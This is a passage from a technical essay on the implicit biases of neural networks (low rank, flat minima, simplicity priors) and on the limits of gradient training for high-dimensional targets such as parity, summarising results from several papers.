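Suppose one component has s\* = 1, another has s\* = 0.1, and both start at 0.001. At time 6, the first has reached 99% of its target and the second only 3%. In a one-layer model, where ds/dt = s\* − s, both would be above 99%. If training stops at this point, the two-layer network's matrix has nearly rank one, so its output depends almost entirely on one weighted sum of the inputs.

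A bias toward low-rank matrices would help in high dimensions, because a d × d matrix of rank r has about 2dr free numbers instead of d². Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found in 2019 that deeper linear networks often reconstructed low-rank matrices better from a small share of their entries.

The effect depends on small starting weights, slows learning if the target has many weak components that matter, and doesn't carry over simply to nonlinear networks. Nadav Timor, Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir proved in 2022 that gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks need not minimise rank, even approximately, although they found a bias towards low rank in sufficiently deep ReLU networks under some conditions.

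### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Large learning rates prevent gradient descent from settling in very sharp minima. If the loss has curvature λ in some direction, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. The distance grows if λ exceeds 2/η, so with η = 0.01, training can't settle where the curvature is above 200.

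Flat minima may also be easier to find. A minimum twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) estimated such volumes for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding wrongly labelled images to the training set produced networks that still fitted the original images, but predicted badly and usually occupied a much smaller volume. This fits the idea that training avoids bad solutions because they are rare. It may also explain why guessing the weights worked on tiny problems.

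But the same study also found sharp solutions that predict well. A network trained on all of MNIST also fits any 1% of the images. In the loss landscape for that 1%, its minimum occupied a much smaller volume than the minima found by training on the 1% alone, yet the network predicted far better. Flatness therefore can't explain why more data helps. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, likewise found that common ways of improving predictions, such as penalising large weights, often lead to sharper minima.

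Sharpness is also hard to define, because doubling the weights of one ReLU layer and halving those of the next leaves the function unchanged but alters most measures of sharpness. Even with a fixed definition, flatness alone does not guarantee good predictions. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs a convex problem in which a flat minimum predicts poorly while a sharp one predicts as well as possible. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) constructs arbitrarily flat solutions for any choice of labels, though gradient descent did not converge to them in the paper's experiments.

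Liang and colleagues proved the most relevant result for high dimension. For two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a ball, the gap between training loss and population risk shrinks for flat solutions as the number of examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where d is the input dimension. When d = 100, halving the gap in that case takes about 10¹⁵ times as many examples. For solutions with small weights, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4), so 16 times as many are enough.

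The difference comes from hidden units that respond to only a few examples near the edge of the ball. Such a unit can have large weights and still add little to the curvature of the loss, and in high dimension there can be a huge number of them. Liang and colleagues saw this when they trained a network on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a large learning rate, each unit responded to at most about 10% of the examples, and the squared error was 1.1, close to the variance of the noise. With a small learning rate and a penalty on the weights, the error was 0.055. Flatness may work better for real inputs, which don't fill a ball evenly, but it can't avoid the curse of dimensionality in general.

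### A prior towards simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for the bias in the architecture before any training. They studied functions with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions. They measured a function's complexity K by how much a standard compression method could shorten its string.

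They then drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of a particular function fell roughly like 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ, so the network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. If the probability fell only like 2^(−0.9K), functions with K = 100 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those with K near zero, and most solutions that fit the data would be complicated.

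Unlike most earlier work, this study could vary the strength of the bias. With tanh units, larger random starting weights weaken it. At the largest weights tested, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average one, but that wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions. When trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks did much worse on simple targets than networks with smaller starting weights. A method that picked at random among all functions fitting the 64 examples did no better than chance on the other 64.

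Peleg and Hein found that larger starting weights can also impair training itself. But as a check on this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' solutions without modelling the training. They multiplied the probability of each complexity under random weights by an estimate of how well functions of that complexity fit the data, and the result matched the trained networks fairly well. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights again made the networks' predictions worse, though there they could test their account only indirectly.

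The advantage fades as the target becomes more complex, and on very complex targets all the networks did badly. A preference for simple solutions can also be harmful when the training data contain a shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features and will fail when the data change. The coloured star that Radhakrishnan and colleagues added to photographs of aeroplanes and trucks is such a feature, since a model can rely on it without learning anything about aeroplanes.

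Mingard and colleagues found the same bias in kernels derived from infinitely wide networks. They therefore present it as a reason large models predict well at all, and expect feature learning to be important in explaining why networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

### When simplicity helps with dimension

A preference for simple functions can help with dimension through the same counting argument as for logic circuits. In the version that Wilson uses, someone fixes a code for describing functions before seeing the data. If a classifier takes K bits to describe and makes no mistakes on n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new inputs is at most

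√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A classifier for small colour images that checks whether z³ − 3z is positive, where z = w·x, can be described in about 49,000 bits at 16 bits per weight. About 1.7 million examples then guarantee an error below 10%. A general cubic has 4.84 billion weights, and at the same precision it needs 2.7 trillion examples for the same guarantee. This kind of bound can be informative for real networks. Wilson cites one by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that puts the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 at no more than 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

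The bias helps only if the target has a short description in the code that the bias favours. The function sin(1000x) is short to write down, but a bias towards low frequencies works against it. The rule that copies every input to the output is equally simple, but its matrix has full rank, so a low-rank bias does not help. No bias can help with every target. If all 2⁶⁴ ways of labelling the 64 unseen inputs in Mingard and colleagues' experiment are equally likely, every method labels half of the inputs correctly on average.

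Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of networks in many sciences is evidence that nature's patterns are simple in the sense that networks favour. That may well be true, but networks' bias towards simple patterns is meant to explain that same success. An independent test would measure the complexity of real targets without using a trained network, and nobody has a good way to do that for photographs or text.

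## Which high-dimensional functions defeat trained networks?

Trained networks fail on two main kinds of high-dimensional function. Some functions take so many numbers to describe that no method could learn them from a realistic amount of data. Others have a short description, but gradient descent gets almost no signal about it from the examples.

### Too many coefficients

A general polynomial of degree k in d variables has on the order of dᵏ coefficients. With fewer examples than coefficients, no method can determine the target, and noise increases the number of examples needed. Least squares with m terms and n examples has an excess squared error of about m/n times the noise variance. Reducing this error to a tenth of the noise variance takes about 1.8 million examples for a cubic in 100 variables, and 48 billion for a cubic on small colour images.

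Networks can match this rate but not beat it. Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with some extra fixed features on inputs spread evenly over a sphere. At each step, their algorithm projects the training errors onto the leading eigenvectors of the network's kernel matrix, using as many eigenvectors as the polynomial has coefficients. This prevents the network from fitting noise with higher-degree terms. They proved that the squared error is then of order dᵏ/n, the best possible rate for kernel regression with a basis of that size.

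The proof needs at least on the order of d²ᵏ examples and an enormous network. Ignoring constants, a cubic in 100 variables would take 10¹² examples and 10⁸⁰ hidden units. Yang and Li say their algorithm learns features because it restricts the network to the right polynomials. But the hidden weights barely change in the proof, so the method is close to kernel regression on a fixed basis. If a target has no structure beyond its degree, adapting the basis to it doesn't help.

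### Parity

Parity is the standard example of a function that is short to describe and hard for networks to learn. The input is a string of d random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd or even. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, so d bits are enough to specify the target.

Noiseless parity is easy for a method that treats the examples as equations. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position belongs to the subset and 0 if not, and so on. Suppose the input has three bits, and the examples are 110 with label odd, 011 with label odd and 111 with label even. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, they give

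s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the subset contains the first and third positions. This procedure is called Gaussian elimination. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the subset with at least 99.9% probability, and solving the equations takes about a million operations.

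Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units to learn parities of d bits. A network of this size can represent any such parity, but accuracy fell as d increased, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The reason is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For the squared loss, the hidden subset affects the average gradient only through the average product of the label and the derivative of the network's output with respect to each weight. Each such derivative is a function of the input. The squares of its correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to its own average square, so its squared correlation with a typical parity is only 1/2ᵈ of that total. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues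 proved that, at any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the possible subsets is at most

G²/2ᵈ

where G measures how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically at most G/32,768. The noise in a gradient averaged over n examples shrinks like 1/√n, so detecting this part takes on the order of a billion examples. For 100 bits it is about 10⁻¹⁵ of G, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help.

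The difficulty comes from not knowing the subset. If the label is always the parity of all the bits, a suitable recurrent network, which reads the input one bit at a time, can learn it. Intermediate labels also help. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of k pictures of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. Networks that also received the slope of each line during training learned within 2,500 steps. Networks that received only the final label learned much more slowly as k grew, until they made no progress in 20,000 steps.

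### Sparse parities

A parity of only a few bits is easier to learn because there are fewer candidate subsets. With three relevant bits out of 30, there are 4,060 candidates, so the informative part of the gradient is typically up to about G/64 instead of G/32,768.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network to compute the parity of two to four bits in inputs of up to 30 bits. With a suitable learning rate, in every case at least a fifth of the SGD runs succeeded within 100,000 steps. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for most of training, then rose quickly to 100%.

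Barak and colleagues show theoretically that the relevant weights grow steadily while the accuracy stays flat. Suppose the input has 31 bits, written as +1 and −1, and the label is the product of two of them. For a ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, the average gradient pushes the two relevant weights with a strength of 0.072 and each of the others with a strength of 0.0025, up to a common factor. The relevant weights therefore grow 29 times as fast as the others, although the network can't yet predict the label. Their experiments also provide evidence against the explanation that the network succeeds by random search. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, and the time to success depended much more on the starting weights than on the order of the examples.

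The push on the relevant weights weakens as the number of relevant bits k rises. It is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), so separating it from the noise takes on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ examples. The table compares this with the number of examples needed to identify the subset with at least 99.9% probability, given unlimited computing time.

| Relevant bits out of 1,000 | Possible subsets | Examples that determine the subset | Examples for the gradient signal |
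|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 29 | 10³ |
| 4 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 46 | 10⁹ |
| 10 | 3 × 10²³ | 88 | 10²⁷ |

Gaussian elimination also works for sparse parities, but it fails once some labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe every method needs a number of steps that grows like d to a power proportional to k, even with very little noise, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief. So Gaussian elimination beats networks on noiseless parities, but no known method does much better than networks on noisy ones.

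These results also depend on each bit being equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose instead that each bit is +1 90% of the time, and the label is the product of ten bits out of 1,000. Each relevant bit then has a covariance of 0.048 with the label, while the others have none. A few thousand examples are enough to tell the relevant bits from the others, compared with the 10²⁷ in the table. Parity is hard for gradient training when no small group of bits carries any information about the label. Cagnetta and colleagues found the same obstacle when they removed the correlations from an artificial grammar.

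### Limits for ordinary SGD

The bound on parity applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs, whereas SGD uses the gradient on one example or a small batch. Theorists usually address this difference with Michael Kearns's statistical query model, which also underlies the limits based on the generative exponent. An algorithm in this model receives only averages over the data, and an adversary may shift each one by up to a fixed tolerance. No such algorithm can learn parities efficiently.

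The query model can overestimate how hard a function is for SGD to learn, because the errors in SGD's gradients come from random sampling and aren't chosen to mislead. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, give an example in which the label equals one of the d input bits. With 1,000 bits, 20 examples nearly always identify the right one, because any other bit has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels. SGD on a simple, sparsely connected network also needs only on the order of log d steps, but their version of the query model predicts a complexity that grows like a power of d.

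Barzilai and Shamir proved limits directly for standard SGD, with a fresh example at each step and no artificial noise. Let s be the strength of the average gradient while the weights have almost no overlap with the hidden directions. Over T steps, the average gradients add up to about Ts, while the random parts grow only like √T because they largely cancel. The average part therefore exceeds the random part only once T reaches about 1/s². For a target with information exponent k in dimension d, s is about d^(−(k−1)/2), so SGD needs about d^(k−1) steps. The proof is difficult because the random parts depend on the current weights and the data, so they aren't a simple random walk.

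This is the rate that Ben Arous and colleagues found for a single unit rescaled to length one after each step. The new theorem doesn't require rescaling and covers two-layer networks, as well as deep ones if the gradients stay well behaved and the first layer has far fewer units than there are inputs. It also applies to multi-index models. If the target is the product of five bounded functions, each with mean zero and its own hidden direction, the exponent is five, and SGD needs about 10¹² examples for 1,000 inputs. The theorem assumes a loss that measures only the correlation between output and label, and it doesn't cover reusing batches or transforming labels, which can make learning much faster.

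The same paper gives a version of parity for continuous inputs. The target is sin(u·x), where x is Gaussian and u is an unknown d-dimensional vector of length √d. The sine oscillates so fast that its positive and negative contributions to the gradient almost exactly cancel. For d = 1,000, the average gradient for one hidden unit is at most about 10⁻²¹⁵ at the start of training. The target's linear coefficient is nearly zero, so it is hard to learn even though its information exponent is 1, which normally makes a target easy.

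Barzilai and Shamir proved that two-layer networks make almost no progress on this target in the first e^(d^(1/3)) steps, if d is large enough and the width grows no faster than a power of d. This holds even if the hidden units are themselves sine functions. The bound is large only when d is very large, since e^(d^(1/3)) is about 22,000 for d = 1,000 and 3 × 10⁴³ for d = 1,000,000. With a gradient as small as 10⁻²¹⁵, training probably takes far longer than the theorem guarantees.

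### Fragile exceptions and noisy labels

Single-index targets with a generative exponent above 2 are hard for every known efficient method, but they are rare. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* describes such targets, apart from parity-like problems, as fine-tuned, because small changes usually make them easy. For example, if the target is z²e^(−z²), where z is a hidden weighted sum of 10,000 input variables, an efficient method needs on the order of 100 million examples. Adding 0.01z to the target gives the labels a linear part, which reveals the direction of the hidden weights after roughly 1.7 million examples.

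Noise is a more common source of difficulty. Suppose the labels are

y = √λ · σ(z) + noise

where σ is an even function and both σ(z) and the noise have variance one, so that λ is the ratio of signal to noise. The noise sensitivity exponent β is the smallest power for which σ(z)^β has a non-zero average product with z² − 1. To find the hidden direction, an efficient method needs some function of the label that is correlated with z² − 1. If σ itself has no such correlation but σ² does, the method has to use something like y², in which the signal σ² is multiplied by λ. Detecting a signal of size λ takes about 1/λ² examples per input.

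*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* proves that when the signal strength λ is small, about 1/λ examples per input variable contain enough information to find the direction, but the best algorithms in a broad class need about λ^(−β). For the fourth Hermite polynomial, β is 2, so with 1,000 input variables and λ = 0.01, about 100,000 examples contain enough information, but these algorithms need about 10 million. For z² − 1, β is 1, so the two numbers grow at the same rate as the noise increases.

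The same exponent determines the gap for noiseless targets that are a sum of p hidden units with different directions. For each unit, the other p − 1 act like noise, with λ equal to 1/p. If the units are even, telling their directions apart takes about p^β examples per input. With 100 units and β = 2, that is 10,000 examples per input, although about 100 per input contain enough information.

### Good approximations that samples can't find

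Many theorems show that some small network approximates the target well. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) asked how much this helps when the target is otherwise known only at a limited number of points. They considered all functions that ReLU networks with m weights can approximate to within m^(−α) for every m, so a large α means that small networks are very accurate. However large α is, any method that guarantees an error below ε everywhere needs at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples, where d is the number of inputs. For ε = 0.1 and d = 100, that is on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ samples.

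The proof places narrow spikes between the samples, much like the tents in the earlier lower bound for smooth functions, and also shows that a small network can represent one spike. In 100 dimensions, a few thousand weights are enough to build a single tent in any one of the 5¹⁰⁰ cells of a grid, but finding it can take about 5¹⁰⁰ samples. A function that a small network can represent may therefore still be impossible to learn accurately everywhere.

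Polynomials have no such gap, since about as many samples as coefficients are enough to achieve the accuracy that approximation theory predicts. This helps explain why they give such accurate solutions to smooth equations in a few variables. But a polynomial of degree p in d variables has on the order of pᵈ coefficients when d is fixed, which is far too many when there are many variables.

The gap is smaller for average error, because a spike in one cell out of 5¹⁰⁰ hardly affects the average. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, showed that the root-mean-square error over the class can't fall faster than about

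N^(−(1/2 + 1/d))

where N is the number of samples. For 100 inputs, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 90 times as many samples, however well networks approximate the target. On the positive side, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that for large α some method comes close to the rate N^(−1/2) in any dimension, though it may need an impractical amount of computation. Networks can therefore be a reasonable choice for moderate average accuracy in high dimension, and a poor one when a user needs many correct digits or a guarantee at every point.

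These limits assume that the user knows only that networks can approximate the target well. Also knowing that the target is smooth or has a small Barron norm can rule out the spikes. Grohs and Voigtlaender found that limiting the depth of the networks or the size of their weights doesn't remove the gap.

### A network built to learn parity

SGD can still learn parities on a neural network built to imitate Gaussian elimination. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved more generally that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time, SGD can do so too on a specially built network. The network's architecture and starting weights depend on the algorithm it imitates, but contain no information about which function in the class is the target.

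In effect, the starting weights set up the network as a computer. Each SGD step stores one example in memory by changing the weights. The network then runs the learning algorithm on the stored examples. This still works if the gradients are slightly noisy.

Using one example at a time is essential. The gradient on a single example can contain the whole input and its label, while averaging over many examples removes nearly everything that depends on the hidden subset. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent with large batches and a little noise fails on parities from any starting weights. Their lower bound on the error rate is

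1/2 − (J/ν) · (1/b + c)^(1/4)

where b is the batch size and ν the size of the noise. J adds up the lengths of the gradients that the same training would produce on random labels, and c is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which is 2⁻ᵈ for parities. If J/ν is 10 and d is large, batches of 100 million examples leave an error rate of at least 40%. With one example per batch, the bound is below zero and rules nothing out.

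The construction shows that the known limits can't apply to every network trained by SGD. These limits concern ordinary architectures with random starting weights, which treat all the inputs alike and so have no built-in way to store and process examples. Barzilai and Shamir's theorem requires well-behaved gradients, so it excludes the special network, where some gradients vanish during training. Barzilai and Shamir leave open whether only such artificial designs violate this condition.
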